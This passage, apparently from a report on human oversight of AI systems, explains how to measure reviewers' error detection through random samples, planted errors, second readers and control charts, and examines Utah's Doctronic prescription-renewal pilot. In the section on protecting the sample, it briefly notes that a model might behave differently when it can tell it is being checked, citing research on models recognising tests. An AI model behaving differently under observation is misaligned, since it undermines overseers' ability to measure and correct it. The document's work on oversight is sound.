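The three hospitals had unusually extensive safety programmes, so their results may not be typical. All the researchers had ties to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the tool and partly funded the study. They counted all harm from care, preventable or not. Staff may see no reason to report an infection they regard as a normal risk of surgery, so the figures do not show that staff concealed 99% of their mistakes.

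*Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar result from a much smaller monthly sample. Reviewers at a Swedish hospital checked 20 random records every month for four years and found 271 adverse events in 960 records. Only 17 of those events (6.3%) were in the voluntary reporting system.

Staff and others filed 24,834 reports in that system over the four years, including reports of near misses. But if the sample was typical, the hospital had about 36,000 adverse events in that time, and staff reported only a small share of them. The number of reports would have given a manager a poor idea of how much harm the system missed.

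Each first-stage reviewer had at most 20 minutes per record, or less than seven hours a month for 20 records. A single month's sample gave only a rough picture. If four of the 20 patients had been harmed, the true share could have been anywhere from 6% to 44%. Accumulating records month after month made the comparison with voluntary reports possible.

Other studies also found that voluntary reports miss most harm, though their estimates differ. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review that found voluntary reporting catches about 4% of the events that trigger-based chart reviews find. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), put the figure at 14% for patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans.

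In 2025, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* examined whether hospitals had recorded harm that the inspector general's reviewers had identified in Medicare patients. Hospitals answered questions about 266 events. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% were missing from the hospitals' systems and another 16% were unclear. The improvement on the earlier study's 14% is hard to interpret, because the later study counted every method a hospital used to find harm, including its own chart reviews. Hospitals were again no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones.

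Staff left 46% of the missing events unrecorded because they did not consider them harm. A refund service could have the same problem if one reviewer counts a payment that is $2 short as an error and another does not. The service should write down its definition of an error before reviewers open the sample, and keep it the same from month to month.

### Protecting the sample

The model should have no influence over which cases reviewers read. Once the output is final, separate software should draw the sample from a list that the model can't edit, such as the payment ledger. If the software draws from the model's own log of completed cases, it will miss any case that the model failed to log. The draw should also be random, because anyone can learn a pattern such as choosing every case number that ends in seven.

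Neither the model nor its operator should know which cases are in the sample. An operator who knew could take more care over those cases, and a model might behave differently if it could tell that somebody was checking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a model can represent internally that it is being tested without mentioning it. CMS's guidance on cervical smears similarly states that the people who first examine the slides should not know which will be rechecked.

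American laboratories must finish the recheck before they report the patient's result, so that they can correct any mistake first. A refund service could hold the sampled payments for the same reason, provided the model can't detect the hold.

Reviewers have to finish every case in the sample, including those that take a long time or have missing records. Suppose they skip 40 of the 400 cases and find 10 errors in the other 360. Treating the 40 as typical gives an estimate of 250 missed errors. But if reviewers skipped those cases because they were hard, many more of them may be wrong. If all 40 were wrong, the estimate would be 1,125. The service should report skipped cases separately instead of replacing them with easier ones.

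Random review also needs a fixed share of reviewers' time. The refund service might reserve 400 of its 1,500 places, leaving 1,100 for flagged cases. If the triggers flag 1,300 cases one month, a manager will be tempted to cut the sample, but a sudden rise in flags may mean that the model or the cases have changed, and the sample is then the best way to find out whether missed errors have risen too. The service could instead lower the confidence threshold to flag fewer cases, and use the sample to measure how many more errors it misses. It will still need the sample if it later reduces other review, as in Utah's prescription pilots.

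A workload limit helps to protect this time in cytology laboratories. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and CMS counts rechecked slides towards that limit, so a laboratory can't add them to a full day's work.

When a laboratory finds a serious abnormality, it must also re-examine any normal smears it still holds from that patient's previous five years. Similarly, when a refund service's sample reveals an error with a clear cause, the service can search past cases for the same cause and repay the customers affected. It should exclude these additional errors from its estimate of the capture rate, because reviewers found them by looking for a known fault.

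## Making sure the reviewer catches the error

Random review shows how many errors the triggers miss, but only if reviewers recognise the errors they read. Flagging a wrong refund for review likewise achieves nothing if the reviewer approves it.

The reviewer detection rate is the share of wrong outputs shown to reviewers that they notice. The refund service's confidence trigger flags 84 of 300 errors. If reviewers notice 70% of those, they correct 59 and approve the other 25, so the service corrects about 20% of its errors even though its capture rate is 28%.

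Errors that reviewers overlook also lower the estimate from random review. The sample of 400 unflagged cases contained 10 errors, which implied 225 missed errors in all. Reviewers who notice 70% of errors would find seven, and the estimate would fall to 158.

| | Reviewers notice every error | They notice 70% everywhere | They notice 80% in flagged cases, 50% in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged errors corrected | 84 | 59 | 67 |
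| Errors found in the sample | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Estimated missed errors | 225 | 158 | 113 |
| Estimated capture rate | 27% | 27% | 37% |

If reviewers miss the same share of errors in flagged and sampled cases, the estimated capture rate doesn't change. It becomes too high if they read flagged cases more closely, which is likely when they know which cases were flagged. The service can reduce this difference by mixing the two in one queue and showing the reason for a flag only after the reviewer has given a first opinion.

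Improving review can correct as many extra errors as improving the trigger. Raising the detection rate from 70% to 90% would have the same effect as raising the capture rate from 28% to 36%. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food benefits, gives a similar result. Its standard assumptions were that AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged. When either figure was cut to 60%, 17 jurisdictions could still reach the target through AI-led review alone.

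Many organisations depend on reviewers without knowing how good they are. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Yorke cites the argument that policies requiring human oversight often assume reviewers have abilities that still need testing.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes between following wrong advice and failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. A refund reviewer might approve a wrong amount the model proposed, or overlook a duplicate claim the model's summary doesn't mention.

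*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports an early experiment on whether people can tell when to trust an algorithm. In it, 1,156 people predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, and 732 predicted whether borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 cases, usually with an algorithm's estimate shown. The estimate improved predictions in most presentation formats, but people who saw it still did worse than the algorithm alone. They also generally didn't rely on it more when it was more accurate, and explaining the estimate didn't improve their predictions. The participants were members of the public, so judges and loan officers might behave differently.

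Professionals can also follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

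Training in the weaknesses of language models doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the three cases without errors were unaffected, the loss on the other three was about 28 points.

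Both groups had AI advice, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice. It can't show how the doctors would have done without any, and some might have made the same mistakes alone.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 consultations that thirteen Spanish family doctors held with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if it was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden, after statistical adjustment.

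Most of the agreement with wrong suggestions may therefore have come from hard cases that misled both the doctor and the AI. The remaining 17 points could be due to automation bias or chance (p = 0.09). One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. Still, a designer who blames automation bias for every error a reviewer approves will expect too much from changing the screen.

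How the screen presents the AI's answer does affect whether reviewers catch errors, though. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors followed the model's wrong radiology diagnoses 63% to 80% of the time when it listed possible diagnoses, compared with 25% to 31% when it gave its standard output or its step-by-step reasoning.

Links to sources can help reviewers, but they can also mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone, then again after seeing a model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases the doctor had been right and the model was wrong. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the model, but in only eight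 of the 23 where they thought one did. The doctors judged the support themselves, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. A genuine policy clause that applies to a different product could mislead a refund reviewer in the same way.

Other trials found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists lost accuracy by adopting its mistake in 12 of those 120. That is 0.2% of all readings but 10% of those where the AI was wrong, and the 10% is the figure to compare with a detection rate. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses, and their oversight usually caught them. The 6.5% counts only what the cardiologists reported, so it may leave out fabrications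 they didn't notice.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics. Doctors' notes were almost indistinguishable whether or not the chatbot had helped with the consultation, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But that comparison didn't isolate the cases where the chatbot was wrong. A detection rate from one kind of work is a poor guide to another, so the refund service has to measure its own.

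### Too many cases and too few errors

Reviewers can also miss errors because most of what they read is right. For example, in a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts in hospital prescribing software. Many overrides were reasonable because the alert didn't matter for that patient, but the habit of dismissing alerts makes it easier to dismiss an important one. In the refund service, 916 of the 1,000 flagged cases are right, so a reviewer who approved them all without reading them would be right 92% of the time.

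*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people detect a smaller share of signals the rarer the signals are and the longer they watch for them. Someone who has read 50 correct refunds in a row expects the next to be correct too, and may need stronger evidence before calling it wrong. In the refund service's random sample, 2.5% of cases are wrong, compared with 8.4% of flagged cases, so reviewers will probably miss a larger share of the errors in the sample.

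Alertness may fade quickly after a visible failure. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They caught 12 of 24 when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

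Reviewers also need enough time. A manager can work out how many cases they can handle by dividing the hours available for review by the time a careful review takes. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, three reviewers who each spend 100 hours a month on cases can handle 1,200. If the triggers flag 1,500 cases a month, the reviewers have only 12 minutes for each. Reviewing all 1,500 carefully would take 375 hours, so the service would need a fourth reviewer for 75 hours a month or 300 fewer flags.

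The manager should estimate how long a careful review takes by timing people who found known errors. Dividing the current workload among the current staff only shows how much time reviewers have now. The manager should also leave slack, since a month with 2,000 cases would cut the time available per case from 12 minutes to nine.

Sending more cases to the same reviewers can reduce the number of errors they correct. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, doubling the flagged cases to 2,000 would raise the number of errors among them from 84 to about 135. But if the extra reading pushed the detection rate below 44%, reviewers would correct fewer errors than the 59 they corrected before the increase.

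### Judging before seeing the answer

One remedy is to have reviewers decide each case before they see the model's answer. Ghanem points out that a reviewer who reads the answer first is no longer independent of it.

There is mixed evidence that people make better decisions when they judge a case before seeing the algorithm's estimate. In Green and Chen's experiment, judging first gave the best results for both kinds of prediction, but only by small margins. On a scale where 1 is perfect, people who judged first averaged 0.782 for defendants and 0.813 for loans, against 0.774 and 0.802 for those who saw the estimate immediately. Judging first also reduced a racial disparity. When the algorithm's estimate of risk was higher than people's own, it raised their predictions more for black defendants than for white ones, but this gap was about 80% smaller among people who judged first.

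In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether 70 American doctors did better when they saw the AI's analysis before or after giving their own. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and doctors working without AI scored 75%. The three-point difference between the first two groups could be chance, but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher on final diagnoses and next steps, by 8.9 points.

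That trial measured overall accuracy with an AI that scored higher than the doctors alone. Relying on such a system raises the average score, even if people become worse at catching its mistakes. A review desk exists to catch those mistakes, so the result doesn't settle which order is better for review.

Judging first also doesn't stop people from changing a right answer to a wrong one. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment all answered first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that the model contradicted. The service can protect those answers by recording the first judgement and sending any disagreement to a second person. In that experiment, the doctor and the model disagreed, with one of them right, in 219 of 736 decisions, so a second person would have had to review at least about 30% of them.

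The model shouldn't see the reviewer's answer either, because it may simply repeat it. In a sample of Everett and colleagues' cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but 3% of the time when the AI did.

Judging first takes longer, because the reviewer has to work out the right refund instead of checking a proposed one. The service could reserve it for high-value payments and the random sample, where an accurate count of errors matters most.

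### Planting known errors

A service can measure the detection rate by adding cases with known errors to the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is about 70%. The service can correct its other figures by dividing them by that rate, which turns the estimate of 158 missed errors back into 225.

Measuring a reviewer's detection rate from real errors alone takes too long. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a workload in which 2% of items have defects. A natural sample of 100 contains two, so missing one changes the measured rate by 50 percentage points. Even with 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 55% to 82%, which would put the number of missed errors between about 190 and 290, before allowing for chance in the sample itself. With 200 planted errors, the interval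 narrows to about 63% to 76%.

The choice of planted errors affects the measured catch rate. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught between 8% and 75% of silent defects, depending on the task. A service that planted only obvious errors would overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. Copying errors that reviewers found in the past would also inflate the rate, because those are the kind that reviewers notice. It is better to copy errors found through customers or payment records, in roughly the mix that the service produces.

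The software must stop planted cases from paying out real money or changing a real patient's treatment. It should also add only a few of them at a time, because a queue with many more errors than usual may make reviewers more alert. Adding 50 planted cases to the service's 1,000 flagged and 400 sampled cases would raise the share of wrong outputs from about 7% to 10%.

Researchers have planted errors in experiments to measure detection, including in Dissanayake and colleagues' study and the Pakistani trial. Planting them in the live review of AI output is still a proposal, and no trial has shown that it makes reviewers better. Telling reviewers their results may help, but that also needs testing. In Green and Chen's experiment, people who learned the outcome after each prediction did worse because they began to make extreme predictions. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught 28%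 of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. Everyone saw their results, so practice could explain the improvement.

### Second readers, review times and override rates

A second person can read some of the same cases without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. Suppose both reviewers read the same 300 flagged cases. The first finds 18 errors and the second finds 17, including 13 that both found. The first reviewer caught 13 of the 17 errors the second found, which suggests a detection rate of 76%. The second caught 13 of the 18 errors the first found, which suggests a rate of 72%.

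Two reviewers, like two models, tend to miss the same errors, so the true rates are probably lower. At 12 minutes a case, the second reading takes 60 hours a month, compared with 10 hours for reading 50 planted cases. However, it uses real errors and corrects some that the first reviewer missed. Breast screening programmes already rely on two readers. Double reading a share of AI output is a reasonable proposal, but there is no direct trial evidence for it.

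Review times are easier to collect. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference may be the time it took to fix the defect. When participants caught a defect, they also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Heart rate and breathing didn't distinguish the tasks where they caught the defect from those where they missed it, and eye movements weren't a reliable guide. A sudden fall in review time is a good reason to check a reviewer's detection rate, but reviewers could easily meet a minimum time by leaving the case open on the screen.

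The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, is easily misread because it counts both corrections and new errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode AI advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so they introduced about twice as many errors as they corrected. More detailed displays changed how often participants followed the advice but did not help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

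The same problem could offset many of the corrections made at the refund service. If reviewers corrected 59 of the 84 flagged errors but also wrongly changed 5% of the 916 correct outputs, they would add about 46 errors, for a net reduction of only 13. Test cases should therefore include some correct outputs, so that the service can count mistaken changes as well as missed errors. Tracking review times and override rates can reveal a problem, but there is no trial evidence that tracking either one improves detection.

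### How reviewers judge their own work

Asking reviewers whether they would notice an error relies on self-assessment again. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of German general practice trainees, one trainee said of an AI's answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." Three participants recalled a case where they had risked being strongly influenced.

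Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for measuring how well they catch errors. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Average confidence barely changed in the second round, even though participants had seen their first-round results and caught more defects. Green and Chen found no condition in which more confident people made better predictions, and in two of the loan conditions more confident people made worse ones. In Davis and colleagues' review, clinicians' self-ratings also often had little relationship with outside measures.

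Dissanayake and colleagues also asked participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and this self-rating was more useful. Sixteen people caught only one of two silent defects, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect. Comparisons between people were less informative, because some gave themselves high ratings whatever they did. A service could send a case to a second reader when a reviewer reports checking it less thoroughly than usual, but it would have to test that trigger as it would test a model's confidence.

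Experience may not correct reviewers' judgement. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had doctors treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classed as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The doctors struggled to learn that the classes made no difference, although the results they saw after each treatment showed it. A refund reviewer usually gets even less feedback, since nobody reports most of the errors they approve.

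Someone outside the review team should therefore choose the planted errors, keep the list and calculate the detection rate. Fifty errors a month among three reviewers is about 17 each. A reviewer who catches 12 of 17 could have a true detection rate anywhere from 44% to 90%, so the service should combine several months of results before comparing individuals. It can act sooner on a low rate for the whole team by sending the reviewers fewer cases or giving them more time.

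## Reducing and restoring review, as in Utah's prescription pilots

An AI system needs the most human review when it is new, because nobody yet knows how often it is wrong or which errors its review triggers miss. Reviewers gradually learn both by checking random samples and planted errors. If the results are good, the organisation can cut review to save labour, but it should first decide what would make it restore that review.

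### Three stages of review

Staged review usually starts with a person approving every output before it takes effect. In the second stage, outputs take effect immediately and a person reads each one soon afterwards. In the third, people read a random sample, plus any cases the triggers flag.

Review after an action can repair an error but, unlike review beforehand, cannot prevent it, so the second stage suits only actions that the service can reverse. In the third stage, most errors outside the flagged cases go uncorrected, and the sample mainly serves to estimate how many there are. Rules for the most serious cases stay in force at every stage.

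If the refund service lets its AI start handling warranty claims, it should first write down the highest error rate it will accept, how many claims it will review to test that rate, and what share of planted errors its reviewers must catch. For a limit of 1%, it could set the passing result at no more than one error found in 473 claims. But if reviewers catch only 70% of errors, that result shows only that the error rate is below about 1.4%.

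Someone who doesn't benefit from the savings should approve each reduction in review. Good results on warranty claims don't justify less review of account closures, so each kind of case should move through the stages separately.

### When to restore review

If the random sample shows a rise in missed errors, the service should go back to reading every case of the affected kind until it finds the cause. A single serious incident, such as a wrongful account closure that costs a customer thousands of dollars, is enough reason to restore approval before action for every case that could go wrong in the same way, without waiting for statistics.

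The service should test again whenever the model version or its instructions change. It can shorten the test by running the new version on past cases with known outcomes. If the old and new versions give different decisions on 200 of 5,000 cases, reviewers can read those 200 in about 40 hours. Some of the differences will be due to chance, since Yorke's identical runs also produced different labels. The new version should still go through a period of full review on live cases, because the past cases may not reveal its new mistakes. Suppliers sometimes change a model without notice, so the service should also run a fixed set of test cases every week.

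New users can make an unchanged model less accurate. If the service expands to another country, customers there may write in a different language and have different legal rights. Their cases should start at the first stage, while review of existing customers' cases stays the same.

A service that has cut its staff may not have enough people to restore review. Reading all 10,000 of the refund service's monthly cases would take 2,000 hours at 12 minutes each, but its three reviewers have only 300 hours a month between them. The service must therefore be able to limit the AI to about 1,500 cases a month and delay the rest or handle them another way.

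### Switching rules in factory inspection

Buyers of manufactured goods have used formal rules for tightening and relaxing inspection since the 1940s. They inspect a sample from each batch and reject the batch if the sample contains too many defects. ISO 2859-1, an international standard for this kind of inspection, has three levels of strictness and sets conditions for moving between them.

| Change | Condition |
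|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two batches fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five batches in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | At least ten batches in a row do well, production is steady and the responsible authority agrees |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails, or production becomes irregular |
| Tightened to no further acceptance | Five batches fail before inspection returns to normal |

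In one of the standard's plans, for goods with a quality limit of 2.5% defective, the buyer inspects 80 items per batch. A batch passes with up to five defective items under normal inspection and up to three under tightened inspection. Under normal inspection, the chance that at least two of the next five batches fail is about 0.2% if 2.5% of items are defective, and 28% if 5% are. Once inspection is tightened, a supplier with 5% defective items has about a 1% chance of passing all of the next five batches, so it is unlikely to return quickly to normal inspection by luck.

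The standard makes it easier to increase inspection than to reduce it. Failed batches trigger tighter inspection automatically, but reduced inspection requires a long record of good results and someone's consent. An AI service can do the same by letting software restore review as soon as a condition is met, while a person decides every reduction.

The refund service could treat each week's unflagged cases as a batch. A buyer can return a failed batch, but the service has already paid its refunds. When a weekly sample fails, the service should therefore search the rest of that week's cases for the same errors.

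### A control chart for drift

Switching rules reduce each batch to a pass or a failure, while a control chart keeps the actual counts. Walter Shewhart, a physicist at the American manufacturer Western Electric, devised the chart in 1924 to separate real changes in a process from ordinary variation.

The refund service reads 400 random unflagged cases a month and expects 10 errors, or 2.5%. The standard deviation of that count is √(400 × 0.025 × 0.975), or about 3.1. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the average, or 19.4, so 20 or more errors in a month would suggest that the error rate has risen. If the rate hasn't changed, a count that high should occur in only about one month in 300.

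The limit catches sudden jumps but can miss gradual ones. If the error rate rose to 4%, there would be 135 more missed errors a month among the 9,000 unflagged cases, but the monthly count would cross the limit less than one month in five. The service can make the chart more sensitive by also tracking the total count for the latest three months. That total should be about 30, with a standard deviation of 5.4 and an upper limit of 46.2.

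| Month | Errors in 400 cases (limit 19.4) | Latest three months (limit 46.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | |
| 2 | 12 | |
| 3 | 10 | 31 |
| 4 | 8 | 30 |
| 5 | 15 | 33 |
| 6 | 17 | 40 |
| 7 | 16 | 48 |

No single month crosses its limit, but the three-month total does in month 7. The service should then restore review and look for a cause that began around month 5, such as a model update. A cumulative-sum chart detects small, lasting changes more systematically by adding up how far each month exceeds a reference value.

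The expected count should come from several months of samples. If the service had set it from a single unlucky month with 15 errors, the upper limit would be 26.4, and monthly counts would seldom cross it even if the true rate doubled to 5%. An unusually low count also deserves attention. A month with no recorded errors is almost impossible at a true rate of 2.5%, so either the system has improved or the reviewers have stopped noticing its mistakes. Planting known errors in the samples can help the service tell which has happened.

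### Doctronic's triggers

Utah has written staged review into a contract with Doctronic, a health technology company whose chatbot renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, suspended enforcement of some licensing rules for 12 months. The service opened in January 2026.

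A patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle of their current medicine. The system looks up the patient in Surescripts, a database of dispensed prescriptions, and the AI asks about symptoms, side effects, other medicines and recent tests. It then recommends a renewal or sends the request to a physician. The agreement contains several checks, listed here from least to most independent of the AI.

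| Check | Source of the information | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity, conflicting answers or a safety concern | The AI's own judgement | The AI doesn't recognise the problem |
| Automated review of every conversation | Another language model | The two models make the same mistake |
| Newer prescription with a different dose or schedule | Surescripts | The database lacks the fact that matters |
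| List of approved drugs | Terms agreed with the state | The AI misreads the drug's name in the photograph |
| Request for a physician | Patient or pharmacist | Neither knows that anything is wrong |
| Monthly sample, in the third stage | Chance | At least 90% of renewals go unread |

The pharmacy record is independent of the AI but incomplete. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full health record may add, including laboratory results, blood pressure trends, a new diagnosis of kidney disease and a hospital's decision to stop the medicine. The memo acknowledges that such information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for.

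Even so, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment. It reasoned that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions without full records, and that a requirement would exclude many people who have no regular doctor. It also argued that the drug list already left out the medicines for which records matter most. That last argument is doubtful because, according to the memo, the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it also proposes requiring laboratory results for blood thinners and the diuretic chlorthalidone, which were on the list.

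For blood thinners, the memo proposes a fixed set of questions about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and planned procedures. A "yes" to any of them would send the request to a physician. This relies less on the AI's judgement than asking it whether a case seems complex, provided that ordinary software records the answers and acts on them. The memo also proposes a compulsory physician visit at about day 90, which depends only on the calendar.

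### Which terms apply

Under the signed agreement, physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy, and then they review 5–10% of renewals each month. In January, Fortune (2026) reported different terms, under which physicians would review 250 renewals in each medication category and then a random 10%.

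The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* largely settles the difference. The parties have changed the agreement so that each group of medicines leaves the first stage separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the state approves. The office lists no change to the later stages. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the second stage will check only 10% of cases, which conflicts with the agreement. The terms therefore appear to be 250 prescriptions per group, then 1,000 patients with review afterwards, then 5–10% a month. It is unclear whether each group needs its own 1,000 patients.

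Physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The first 12-month term ended in October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the state.

The change to separate groups is an improvement because, if one request in 50 is for a blood thinner, the first 250 requests overall would include only about five, far too few to justify ending review for those drugs. But the new rule counts prescriptions instead of patients. Fierce Healthcare reports that many people quickly return for a second or third prescription, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 people. If the AI overlooks a patient's kidney disease, all of that patient's renewals may be wrong for the same reason.

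Even 250 independent reviews without an error would show only that the error rate is below about 1.2%. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, 250 reviews have a 78% chance of including no dangerous renewals. Adding the second stage's 1,000 patients, with one renewal each, cuts that chance to 29%. In that stage, however, patients receive the medicine before a physician reviews the case.

The third stage would also be slow to reveal a decline in accuracy. Suppose Doctronic processes 1,000 renewals a month, 3% of them are wrong and physicians review 5%. Each month's sample would typically contain one or two wrong renewals, and a control chart would signal only if it contained at least six. If the share of wrong renewals doubled, the chart would take about 13 months on average to signal. With a 10% sample, it would take about seven months.

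The agreement names benchmarks for each stage but gives no figures for them. Some have little to do with safety, such as the share of requests that the AI approves, which a company could raise by sending fewer cases to physicians. The state can demand a plan to fix problems or end the pilot at any time, but the agreement doesn't define a step for returning from a later stage to an earlier one.

It also has no reset after a change to the AI, although Doctronic's proposal includes updating the AI regularly and training it on clinical outcomes. The health law scholar Michelle Mello has warned that a company may make significant changes to a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than at the start, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

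### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of requests, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the first physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. The AI sent the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, who agreed with that decision in 69% of cases and considered it too cautious in 31%.

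| Result | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI sent the request to a physician, who agreed | 193 |
| AI sent the request to a physician, who found this overly cautious | 87 |
| Total | 1,000 |

Once physicians stop reviewing renewals before they are issued, the 22 renewals that neither physician accepted would go straight to the pharmacy. The AI gave no sign that anything was wrong with them, so only an external check could stop them. In the second stage, a physician would see them after the patient could already have the medicine. In the third stage, a 5–10% sample would include one or two of them.

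If the physicians' final judgements were right, 215 of the 1,000 requests needed a physician and the AI escalated 193 of them, a capture rate of 90%. If the first physician was always right, 258 requests needed a physician and the capture rate was 75%. But a request for more information doesn't mean the renewal would have harmed the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and physicians as ranging from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk.

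The 97% figure is probably too favourable. A second physician reviewed the renewals the first had questioned, but apparently not the 655 the first had approved. The second review could therefore turn a disagreement with the AI into an agreement, but never the reverse. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. A fair test of that claim would have a second physician read a random sample of all the requests without seeing the first physician's decision or the AI's.

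The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If the patient didn't report failing kidneys and the pharmacy record didn't show them, the AI and the physician could both wrongly approve the renewal. Independent reviewers with access to patients' full records could measure how often this happens. The state has started an independent review and plans outside validation of Doctronic's data.

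Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. If there were 250 requests, about 180 would have been recommendations for renewal, including about five that neither physician accepted. The true share could then be between about 1% and 6%, so the 22 in the table could be between 7 and 46.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that, having seen the overly cautious decisions, the company could tune the system to approve more requests. This could spare physicians up to 87 cases per 1,000. But if the change also let through a tenth of the 193 justified escalations, the number of unflagged renewals that physicians would reject would nearly double, from 22 to 41. After a change like this, the system should return to full review, at least for the affected drugs. The state's AI office has welcomed the system's caution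 and said it isn't rushing to reduce it.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the program's immediate suspension. In its letter, the board objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live, and argued that a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works at each refill (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told the Associated Press (via The Philadelphia Inquirer) that patients' conditions have often changed after six months, and that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding.

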